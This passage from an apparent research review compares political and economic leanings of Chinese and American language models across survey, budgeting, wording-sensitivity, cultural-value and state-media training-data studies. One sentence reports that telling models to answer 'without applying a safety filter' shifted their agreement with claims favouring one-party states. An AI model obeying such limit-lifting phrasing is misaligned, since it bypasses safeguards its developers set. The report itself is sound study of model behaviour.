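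Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair, with a correlation across the spending lines of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. GPT-4o was the outlier. For Spain, its correlation was 0.80 with Claude and 0.76 with DeepSeek. The researchers had expected the three American models to resemble one another and DeepSeek to differ, but DeepSeek differed as expected only on gender equality, to which it gave less than the American models did.

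Claude and DeepSeek favoured the same spending lines, with a correlation of 0.99 between their budgets, but differed by 9 points on pensions. The published significance tests are unreliable. With six budgets per model, the statistic used to compare two models (the Mann–Whitney U) can't exceed 36, yet the paper reports 555 and 628 for pensions. The researchers seem to have counted each spending line as a separate budget, which makes the sample look larger than it is. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on pensions in Spain is clear enough without a test, because it is nearly 18 points and the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.8 points for Claude and 2.4 for GPT-4o.

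On this task, the models' answers differed by company rather than by country, but only one model per company was tested, so the differences may be specific to those models. The task also can't show whether a model prefers the state to the market. The total was fixed and all of it was public money, so a model couldn't propose lower taxes or private pensions.

### Growth, the environment and development

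Few studies directly test language models' attitudes to economic development. The question studied most is whether growth should come before the environment, and the only study that compares models by country of origin on this question finds no clear difference.

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models from the United States, China, Germany and France a German-language questionnaire from a long-running survey of environmental attitudes in Germany. Ten items form an index of how people think about the environment, and three of them concern growth: whether industrialised countries have reached the natural limits of growth, whether people must find ways to live well without it, and whether more of it is needed "even if it harms the environment". Seven other items form an index of emotional reactions. Nineteen models scored higher (greener) than the German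 public on both indices, and four scored lower on both. Neither index was significantly related to the models' country of origin.

That result averages over more than growth, so it could hide a difference on the three growth items, which Kunkel and colleagues do not report separately. They also left out some weak models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which failed simple factual questions such as "Paris is located in Spain". In Kennedy and colleagues' study, a model of the same size and generation had the strongest preference for socialist articles.

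The German questionnaire measures opinions one at a time. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, made GPT-4o-mini trade off several outcomes at once. He told the model that it was a minister or central bank governor and asked how strongly it would support a policy, from 0 to 100. He varied the policy's forecast effects on seven outcomes, in every combination. The table shows how much each change moved the score on average.

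| Forecast | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Higher growth | +2.9 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Greater inequality | −14.3 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |

By these figures, a policy with high growth and more pollution would score about 11.5 points lower than one with low growth and less pollution. Chupilkin repeated the test for a fiscal stimulus with GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Growth again had little influence, and pollution always mattered more.

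He describes this as a left-of-centre orientation, but the two growth forecasts were closer together than the two pollution forecasts. Growth rose in both versions, by 0.5 or 2 percentage points, whereas pollution rose in one and fell in the other. Unemployment was also listed separately, which removes a major reason for wanting growth in the short run. Growth forecasts that ranged from recession to boom might have affected the scores much more. All five models were American, so the experiment can't show whether a Chinese model would give growth a higher priority.

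Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of Chinese and American models on industrial policy, or on whether poor countries develop better under state direction or free markets. The existing evidence is indirect, such as the ratings of politicians associated with nationalisation or free enterprise. The economists' panel has 30 statements on development, which is too few to compare individual models because a match rate of 55 per cent would have a standard error of 9 points. The World Values Survey question about choosing between growth and the environment would be a simple place to start, because Chinese and American respondents have already answered it.

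## Whether the differences survive a change of wording

A model's answer depends partly on the wording of the question. If a small change of wording reverses the answer, researchers who test only one wording will record an opinion that the model doesn't consistently express. This could also distort comparisons between Chinese and American models, because the same wording may affect one model more than another.

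### Forced choices and paraphrases

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't stay neutral. Their answers produce an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts designed to force a choice.

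The researchers first listed the options without telling the models to pick one. Five of the ten models gave at most one valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 76 per cent. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 refused, so a forced choice mostly replaces balanced replies. When the researchers told the models to pick an option and added that the user would otherwise lose their job, the Llama 2 models largely stopped giving valid answers.

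They then tried ten versions of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the version, and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". GPT-3.5's economic score ranged from −1.5 to −3.2, and Mistral's from −3.6 to −6.0. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every version.

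Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice test, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements were towards the right, but a general tendency to disagree more in free text could produce that shift even if free text doesn't bring out right-wing views. This is because a model can switch to disagreement only on statements it agreed with before, and for a left-leaning model most of those are probably left-wing.

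Answers to questions about the economy seem to be among the less stable ones when the wording changes. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each question from the World Values Survey and got inconsistent answers to 56.3 per cent of the questions. The 45 questions with the least stable answers included some on economic equality and on the importance of developing the economy. But most changes were small. For 95.5 per cent of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it.

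An instruction can have a larger effect. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told models in some prompts to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Average agreement that a one-party state has an advantage in efficiency rose by 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 3, more than a full answer category. It rose in 11 of 12 model variants, although the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

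The Oversight Board asked yes-or-no questions about protest and support for governments, and this format itself distorts answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that changing questions to yes-or-no form significantly altered the answers across models and tasks, in English, German and Polish.

### Do models have stable cultural values?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind comparisons of models with national cultures:

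- **Stability:** a model's closeness to a culture stays much the same when the format of the test changes.
- **Extrapolability:** closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts closeness on others.
- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture.

They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, so the results don't cover any Chinese model.

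One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection by Durmus and colleagues, with answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data.

A format effect of 0.114 is about a third of a step on a four-point question. In the World Values Survey, the Chinese and American publics differ by at least 0.27 on confidence in their governments. The format effect would not hide a gap that large between two models, but it could easily hide or create a gap of a few hundredths.

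Some researchers prefer to infer a model's values from its choices instead of asking about them directly. Khan and colleagues tested this method too. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and had the five models rate the letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the scores on three of six cultural dimensions, so this method is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

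To test extrapolability, meaning whether a few value dimensions give the same picture as the full set, the researchers had the models answer a 24-question values survey as citizens of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by the answers on all six dimensions, then on fewer. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a limit of narrow questionnaires in general.

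The models did poorly on steerability, the ability to answer as people from a given country would. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance may come from comparing national averages with the answers of models that respond nearly the same way every time. Even a model that always picked a country's most common answer could be far from that country's average.

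Khan and colleagues tested a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others by asking it to compare lives in 11 countries. The model favoured some countries when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when it had one. The forced answers could still reflect a weak preference that the neutral option concealed, but they can't show that the model would express it if allowed not to choose. Similarly, Kennedy and colleagues found that Qwen's strong preference for socialist financial articles over capitalist ones shrank when a neutral article was available.

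### A stable direction and an unstable position

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. They asked each question four times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the economic scores, where a lower number is further left.

| Model | Origin | English | Spanish | French |
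|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | China | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| GPT-4o | United States | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| Mistral Large | France | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model stayed left of centre in every language, but the distance from the centre varied greatly. GPT-3.5 scored almost 5 points further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left.

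In English, Qwen, the only Chinese model, was the furthest left on economics. In French, it was further right than every model except GPT-3.5. Qwen's own score hardly changed, but other models moved left past it. Compared with English, four of the ten pairs of models swapped order on the economic scale in Spanish, and four did in French. Mistral Large was only 0.22 points further left than Qwen in French, so the order of that pair could change in another run.

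Of the 13 shifts that held up best across different selections of questions, 12 also held up when new machine translations replaced the official ones. Rewording the questionnaire within each language had more effect. It eliminated GPT-3.5's 2.1-point economic shift between English and Spanish and gave Qwen a 1.5-point shift to the left, where the official wording had shown none. Differences between languages also appeared on a second political test, but partly in other models and directions.

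Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a contrary study by Weeber and colleagues, which tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice tools in five Western European languages and found very few differences between the languages. Neither study used Chinese, so neither shows how much prompting in Chinese changes models' answers.

Debevc and colleagues tested a Chinese model family, Qwen 3, and an American one, Google's Gemma 3, under many more conditions and found that they leaned in a similar direction. They gave the models the Political Compass in 14 languages, using 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, option order and other features of the prompt. The largest Gemma model favoured the left-wing side on 71 per cent of the economic statements and the largest Qwen model on 67 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a model that ignored the statements. Changing the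 language typically shifted the models' scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, but the answers stayed in broadly the same region.

The leftward lean is fairly robust, at least on this questionnaire, and appears in models from both countries. A single test in English is not nearly enough to show that a Chinese model is half a point further left than an American one.

### When a model gives the same answer every time

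Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3 each of 42 World Values Survey questions 100 times. On average, a model's most common answer accounted for over 80 per cent of its replies, and raising the temperature seldom changed this much. One question was whether the government should put higher health spending or lower taxes first. Asked in Chinese, Qwen chose health spending every time and DeepSeek 72 per cent of the time. In the human survey, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents and 49 per cent of Americans chose it. (The paper says the researchers accessed the models in May 2024, before GPT-5 or Qwen 3 existed, so it is unclear exactly which versions they tested.)

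Qwen's 100 per cent measures how consistently one program answers, so it doesn't show that Qwen favours public spending far more strongly than the Chinese public does. A person who slightly preferred health spending would also choose it every time if asked a hundred times.

The margin of error can also mislead, because it applies only to the wording tested. If a model gives the same answer a hundred times, the standard error is zero, but the answer could still change if the question were reworded. Averaging over several questions can hide one-sided answers, for instance when a model always chooses the state on one question and the market on another.

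A low temperature setting can make models look less stable than they are, because it concentrates their answers on the most likely option. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives health spending a probability of 55 per cent, and a new wording lowers this to 45. If the software samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, the share choosing health spending falls by about 10 points. At a temperature of zero, it falls from 100 per cent to zero. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made their larger models' answers more sensitive to the prompt. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, as did Khan and colleagues in their main experiments, so both studies may have overstated the instability that users would see.

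Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the method of choosing a model's words can change how closely its answers match a country's. He gave four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey and calculated the average squared difference between their answers and those of each country's population, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its difference from the American public was 0.022 with sampled answers and 0.188 when the software always picked the most likely word. For Qwen, the figures were 0.062 and 0.199. Differences between countries ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). Depending on the method, Mistral could therefore look about as close to Americans as another Western public, or further from them than any two countries were from each other.

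Despite the close match, Mistral differed from Americans in how its answers to different questions correlated. People who hold one view are often more likely to hold certain others, and when Libovický compared these patterns, Mistral was further from Americans than any two of the human populations were from each other.

### Models that play survey respondents

Researchers can try to get more varied answers by asking a model to play many people. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 and a small Qwen 3 model descriptions of more than 2,300 real American survey respondents, using up to eight characteristics such as age, income and religion. The 31 survey questions included confidence in major companies, private banks, the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, but not in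 the national government.

The descriptions hardly helped the models match respondents' real answers. Llama was right 37.0 per cent of the time without them and 36.6 per cent with them, while Qwen improved from 39.1 to 39.8 per cent. Random guessing would have been right 27.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy changed little on most questions but noticeably on a few, including confidence in the United Nations, where both models matched the exact answer more often. The researchers collected only one reply for each respondent and question and didn't vary the wording, so part of the change on individual questions could be chance.

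Gao and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5. Telling it to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50 raised its match with that group's answers from 0.32 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. The two results are hard to compare because matching a group's overall answers is easier than predicting each person's, and GPT-5 is a much stronger model.

### What repetition and paraphrasing can fix

The usual remedies are to repeat each question, paraphrase it, reorder the options, allow free-text answers and give every model the same prompts. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) automates the paraphrasing and reordering. Each remedy deals with a different part of a model's score:

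score = m + f + g + e

Here m is the model's average over all reasonable wordings, f is the chosen wording's effect on every model, g is its extra effect on this model, and e is chance variation between runs. Giving two models the same prompt removes f from the difference between them, and averaging over repeated runs reduces e, but only averaging over several wordings reduces g.

Suppose the choice of wording typically shifts a model's score by 10 percentage points, independently of its effect on other models. If the researcher uses only one wording, the measured difference between two models will typically be off by about 14 points (10 × √2), however often the question is repeated. Averaging over 25 unrelated wordings reduces the error to about 3 points. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so the improvement is probably smaller.

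Reordering the options removes a different artefact, a model's tendency to pick options by their position. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass would score 4.36 points towards authoritarianism. Reversing the options in half of the tests cancels this out, but the resulting score of zero looks like moderation even though the model's answers did not depend on the statements. The smallest Gemma model scored near zero, and its answers to individual statements did not lean in either direction more often than expected by chance.

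Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it introduces new sources of error. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found more variation between runs in free text than in survey answers. Pairs of model judges in that study agreed on whether a reply was for, against or neutral only 70 to 78 per cent of the time for open-weight models and 40 to 58 per cent for closed ones. Changing the format can also change how models rank. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model had the highest bias score of those tested with fixed options and the lowest with open answers, though some of that drop may come from the judge's cautious scoring.

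These remedies work best for large differences that appear across many prompts. Lim and Röttger used 300 writing requests per issue in each language, so an odd phrase is unlikely to explain why models wrote much more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese. The Oversight Board's yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence of how much models differ, but every model was asked the same ones. Wording could explain the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on China (100 against 3 per cent favourable) only if it affected the two models very differently.

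Small differences are much less likely to survive a change of wording. In the survey of personal values, all the models leaned towards American answers, and this lean was ten times as large as the difference between Chinese and American models. A rewording could plausibly remove that difference. GPT-5's narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 in matching Chinese opinion is similarly doubtful, as is the exact order of neighbouring models in Vals AI's ranking.

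## Whether answers follow the institutions and the text behind each language

Lim and Röttger found that models wrote more favourably about Chinese issues in Chinese than in English, but they couldn't show why. Two other studies looked for a cause by comparing many languages. One tested whether answers vary with the quality of the institutions where people speak a language, and the other whether they vary with the amount of text online in that language, but Chinese fitted neither pattern.

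### Bribes, protests and unpaid taxes

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether a community's experience of its institutions leaves traces in its language that models pick up in training. People may describe tax evasion as cheating where taxes visibly pay for public services, but as a reasonable response where officials steal the revenue. A model could then judge evasion more leniently in the second community's language. Such a judgement depends partly on whether the government deserves compliance, though it is not a statement of confidence in government.

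He used nine languages: Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. To measure institutional differences, he combined three published indices, on corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. He put them on a common scale, treated each language's three scores as a point in space, and measured the distance between points. Each language got a single set of scores, although English, Swahili and Bengali have many speakers in more than one country.

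Five American models and DeepSeek-V3 rated how acceptable a person's decision was in short scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 15 scenarios, the rating could depend on how well institutions work, as when a driver bribes a police officer or citizens hold a banned protest. Nine control scenarios were about private matters, such as lying to a friend. GPT-4o produced each language version from an English original.

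If the hypothesis is right, ratings should differ more between languages on the institutional scenarios than on the controls, and the gap between two languages' ratings should grow with the distance between their institutions. Study 1 supported neither prediction. The standard deviation between languages averaged 0.188 on the institutional scenarios and 0.200 on the controls. The correlation between rating gaps and institutional distance was 0.376, which was not significant (p = 0.101). The 36 pairs of languages are not independent, because each of the nine languages appears in eight of them. Powdthavee therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the languages many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as high.

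### An explanation that came after the result

Powdthavee then proposed that the scenarios had been too explicit. He suggested that post-training teaches models to react the same way in every language to wording about corruption and other institutional failures, which hides what they learned from each language's text. For Study 1, he had instead predicted that these same explicit scenarios would produce differences between languages. But he registered the new explanation as a prediction before collecting the data for Study 2, so that study could test it fairly.

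Study 2 added ambiguous versions of the scenarios. In the explicit version of the police scenario, the driver knows that contesting a charge is costly and rarely works. In the ambiguous version, some challenges succeed and others fail. The table gives the main results. The two averages in its first row come from the published figures for each scenario.

| Prediction | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Languages differ more on ambiguous than on explicit scenarios (main prediction) | 0.180 against 0.148 | 0.086 |
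| Languages differ more on ambiguous than on control scenarios | Yes | 0.007 |
| Languages differ more on explicit than on control scenarios | Not significant | 0.142 |
| Rating gaps follow institutional distance, ambiguous scenarios | r = 0.158 | 0.206 |
| The same, without Chinese | r = 0.517 | 0.033 |

The test of the main prediction was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The prediction may still be right, because the ambiguous version produced larger differences in 12 of the 15 scenarios. However, the other three included large differences in the opposite direction.

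Powdthavee relies mostly on the second and third rows, where ambiguous scenarios differed significantly from the controls and explicit ones did not. That doesn't establish that ambiguous and explicit scenarios differ from each other, which the first row tests. Answers on the controls also varied less between languages in Study 2, averaging only about 0.10, judging by the published effect sizes, compared with 0.200 in Study 1. The explicit scenarios in Study 1, at 0.188, varied about as much between languages as the ambiguous ones did in Study 2. So the result is significant more because answers on the controls were unusually uniform than because answers on the ambiguous scenarios were unusually varied.

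The correlations with institutional distance were unstable too. With explicit scenarios, the correlation was 0.376 in Study 1 and −0.277 in Study 2. Powdthavee found that it was significantly higher for ambiguous than for explicit scenarios in Study 2 (p = 0.036), but he calculated this as if the 36 overlapping pairs were independent. He had also planned to correct for testing several hypotheses at once, but used Bayes factors, another measure of evidence, instead.

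Even if ambiguity increases the differences, post-training may not be the reason. The ambiguous scenarios still mention police officers, payments and taxes, so a model that reacted to such words would react to both versions. A simpler explanation is that the explicit version describes how badly the institutions work, while the ambiguous one leaves the model to make assumptions, which may vary by language. That would support the original hypothesis without any suppression. Testing models before and after post-training could help decide between the two explanations, but Powdthavee tested only finished models.

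### The Chinese exception

Ratings in Danish and Chinese were nearly the same, although the institutions behind these languages differed the most. Ratings in Chinese and Hindi were among the most different, despite similar institutions. Powdthavee gives two reasons: models answer like Westerners even when prompted in Chinese, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found, and DeepSeek's political moderation changes its Chinese answers.

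Both reasons for excluding Chinese are plausible, but he offered them after seeing which language didn't fit the pattern, and he describes the result without Chinese as a hypothesis for future studies. A researcher with nine languages could drop any one of them and probably justify the choice in most cases. Excluding Chinese also removes the language that matters most for comparing Chinese and American models.

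The DeepSeek result is more directly relevant. In Study 1, DeepSeek's average rating of the institutional scenarios in Chinese was 2.36, compared with 2.84 for four American models. The gap was smaller in English (2.71 and 2.94). Study 2 again found DeepSeek stricter in Chinese on these scenarios, but not on the controls. The average covers both bribery and protest, so it could reflect disapproval of corruption as well as deference to the authorities.

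### The amount of text online

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler cause in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 languages, each time telling the model to answer as a citizen of a country where people speak the language. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from that country's average by at least half the average. For example, if Kenyans averaged 8 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 4 would be an error.

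The researchers estimated how much text each language has online from its share of the world's websites, using a logarithmic scale so that every tenfold increase counts the same. This measure accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error rates between languages for GPT-4o and 72 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

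Seventeen of the questions were about confidence in institutions, including the government, the courts, banks and major companies. Their topic group showed no clear gap between languages with a lot of text online and languages with little. The gaps were in security, ethics and political systems. The final list also left out the survey's questions on income equality, private ownership and competition. The overall correlation is therefore weak evidence about trust in government and even weaker evidence about economic policy.

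The scoring rule may have created part of the ethics gap. These questions use the survey's ten-point scale, on which 1 means never justifiable. If a country averages 1.5, the margin is 0.75, so a model's answer of 2.5 counts as an error. If a country averages 6, the margin is 3, and an answer one point too high is well within it. The same size of mistake is therefore more likely to count as an error for countries with stricter views on divorce or abortion, and several of the languages with little text online come from such countries.

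Kazemi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the main analysis. The Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions, and in an earlier version the error rate for Mandarin was higher than its share of websites predicted. They suspected censorship and spam in the Chinese text available for training. If so, the content of the text would matter more than the amount.

### Newer studies with more countries

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found the same basic pattern when they tested nine open-weight models on 160 World Values Survey questions for 59 countries. Most models' answers matched the survey better for countries with higher GDP per person, more internet use and better governance. The researchers wrote the prompts for this test in English, so poor translation into local languages can't explain the result.

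One of their examples suggests another possible cause. About 60 per cent of Americans and over 95 per cent of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, but the Chinese model GLM-4 predicted about 40 per cent for both. A model that spreads its predictions over several options will do badly when nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer, however much text about that country it was trained on.

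Liu and colleagues, whose comparison included GPT-5, doubted that the amount of text alone explained the fit. DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, although neither has much text online. But answers in both countries were even closer to the worldwide average than to DeepSeek's. A model that gave roughly average answers would match them even if its training data contained little about either country.

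Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, compared 20 countries and found that fit correlated very strongly with both web content and GDP. The United States was so far ahead of the others on fit and web content that it may account for much of the correlation. China has a large economy but a small share of web content, and its fit was middling, which made web content a better predictor than GDP. But the GDP figures seem to be national totals, and China is much less rich per person, so wealth per person could predict the same middling fit.

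### Why the corpus can't be isolated this way

Six languages appear in both Powdthavee's study and the table of web content that Kazemi and colleagues compiled. A higher corruption score means less perceived corruption.

| Language | Share of websites, % | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7 | 65 |
| Japanese | 4.5 | 73 |
| Chinese | 1.2 | 42 |
| Indonesian | 1.2 | 34 |
| Hindi | 0.04 | 38 |
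| Swahili | 0.0015 | 41 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6 when the website shares are on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model matches Japanese respondents better than it matches Swahili-speaking Kenyans. The reason could be that Japanese has 3,000 times Swahili's share of websites, but Japan is also richer and less corrupt than Kenya, and has a freer press. The translation may matter too. A native speaker who checked the Swahili questionnaire noted that its word for religion, "imani", doesn't fully mean religion. Any one of these, or several together, could produce the better match.

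A factor with no effect can look like a strong cause if it is correlated with the real cause. Suppose wealth alone determines how well a model matches a country, with a correlation of 0.9, and wealth has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of text online. The amount of text would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the match. It would seem to explain 52 per cent of the variation, more than the 44 per cent found for GPT-4o.

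Researchers can try to separate the two by including both in a regression, but this works poorly with few languages. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, 21 languages are about as informative as 8 would be if the predictors were unrelated (21 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 7.6). Adding press freedom and translation quality as predictors would reduce that number further. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for GDP per person.

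Adding more countries helps identify a cause only if the predictors are not closely correlated. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models' errors were smaller in countries with more internet access and higher GDP per person. Depending on the model, internet access explained 8 to 24 per cent of the variation in errors, and GDP per person explained 11 to 27 per cent. Those ranges are too similar to favour either cause. A 37-country audit of press freedom and models' answers faces the same difficulty.

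Comparing similar countries rules out some alternative explanations. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) included Danish and Dutch, whose speakers live mainly in two rich countries with free presses. They reasoned that answers in Danish should resemble Danish opinion if pretraining text decides a model's values, and American opinion if post-training does, because most post-training is in English. Three of six models were closer to Americans when prompted in Danish, and five of six when prompted in Dutch, so the results did not clearly support either prediction. Models with more skill in a language did not consistently match its speakers' opinions better, and how consistently a model answered was a better predictor of the match.

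Jian and colleagues tested the effect of text more directly. They compared a Llama 2 model with versions further pretrained on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text, and gave all the models the same instruction training afterwards. The average match improved for all six language groups, by about 1.6 per cent for Arabic. That gain is small, but the standard deviation between countries in the main test was only 3 to 5 per cent of the average match, so extra text could account for some of the differences. With the same Arabic text, the match improved by 3.4 per cent for Morocco but fell by 1.2 per cent for Jordan.

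## Tracing Chinese state media from training data to answers

Comparisons between languages can't isolate the effect of the training corpus. Waight, Yang and colleagues instead traced Chinese state-coordinated media from web pages into training data, then looked for its effects in models' answers. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), consists of six studies. None covers the whole path from an official script to a chatbot's reply, so the argument depends on how well the studies fit together.

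The researchers had two collections of state-coordinated text. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. Both party and commercial newspapers printed such articles. The other collection contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

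### Official wording on ordinary websites

The researchers searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training corpus with nearly 190 million Chinese documents. CulturaX is derived from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity between their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. For example, two pages with 400 distinct sequences each would have to share at least 80 of them (80 ÷ √(400 × 400) = 0.2). Two research assistants checked samples of the pairs by hand. Among pairs just above the threshold, one found signs of copying in 86 per cent and the other in 95 per cent.

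The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part. The share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football and the weather. One of the political search terms combined the word for "economy" with "society" or "development", so official wording is also unusually common in Chinese text about economic development.

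The researchers found that CulturaX has about 41 times as many documents that share passages with state-coordinated media as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts state-coordinated text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for both kinds of text in the same way, the ratio was about 12. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), a plain-language account by the same researchers, gives only the larger figure.

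Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a fiction site and the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official articles, and the researchers think standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. Removing every known government and news site from the corpus would therefore leave most of this wording in place.

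A matching page doesn't necessarily praise the government, since a critic might quote an official statement at length. Such critics are probably rare on an internet that the state censors.

### Completing official phrases from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so a search of CulturaX can't show what their models learned from. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether the models could complete official phrases from memory. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many that are typical of other Chinese web text. In January 2025 they gave the first ten words of each phrase to GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was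 less than 40 per cent of the longer ending's length.

The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, rates at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. Models reproduce very little of what they were trained on. For comparison, an earlier study estimated that one smaller model could reproduce about 1 per cent of its training data.

Some of the phrases are slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "four confidences", which a model could also have learned from a foreign newspaper or a critical essay. To test whether the models had memorised whole articles, the researchers chose three-sentence passages at random from scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. From 6,499 articles, many of them versions of the same text, the five models together completed 37 different passages, and Claude Opus completed 26 of them. Four of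 the models reproduced part of Xi Jinping's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow. Such messages follow a formula, and the models' versions differed from the original by 27 to 36 per cent, so the models may have guessed some of the text.

These tests make it very likely that the training data included official text or pages that quote it. They don't show how much of this text there was or whether it changed the models' opinions.

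*Memorization Evidence* (2026), a page on the paper's companion website, repeats the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Newer and larger models had higher memorisation rates, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. They also searched the whole reply for the best match, rather than only its beginning. They rescored the old replies the same way, but a longer reply gives more chances of a match. Comparisons between official and ordinary phrases within one model are less affected, because both sets of phrases were tested under the same conditions.

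### Adding scripted news to a model

Ideally, researchers would train one large model many times on different mixtures of text and compare the answers. That would cost too much, so Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining on Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese text, so it had probably seen almost no state-coordinated media. The researchers made three versions by adding up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of these types:

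- scripted news articles
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with state-coordinated documents left out

They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, gave every copy the same post-training in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a base model that had received only the post-training, and judged which was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents made no difference, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the copy's answer almost 80 per cent of the time.

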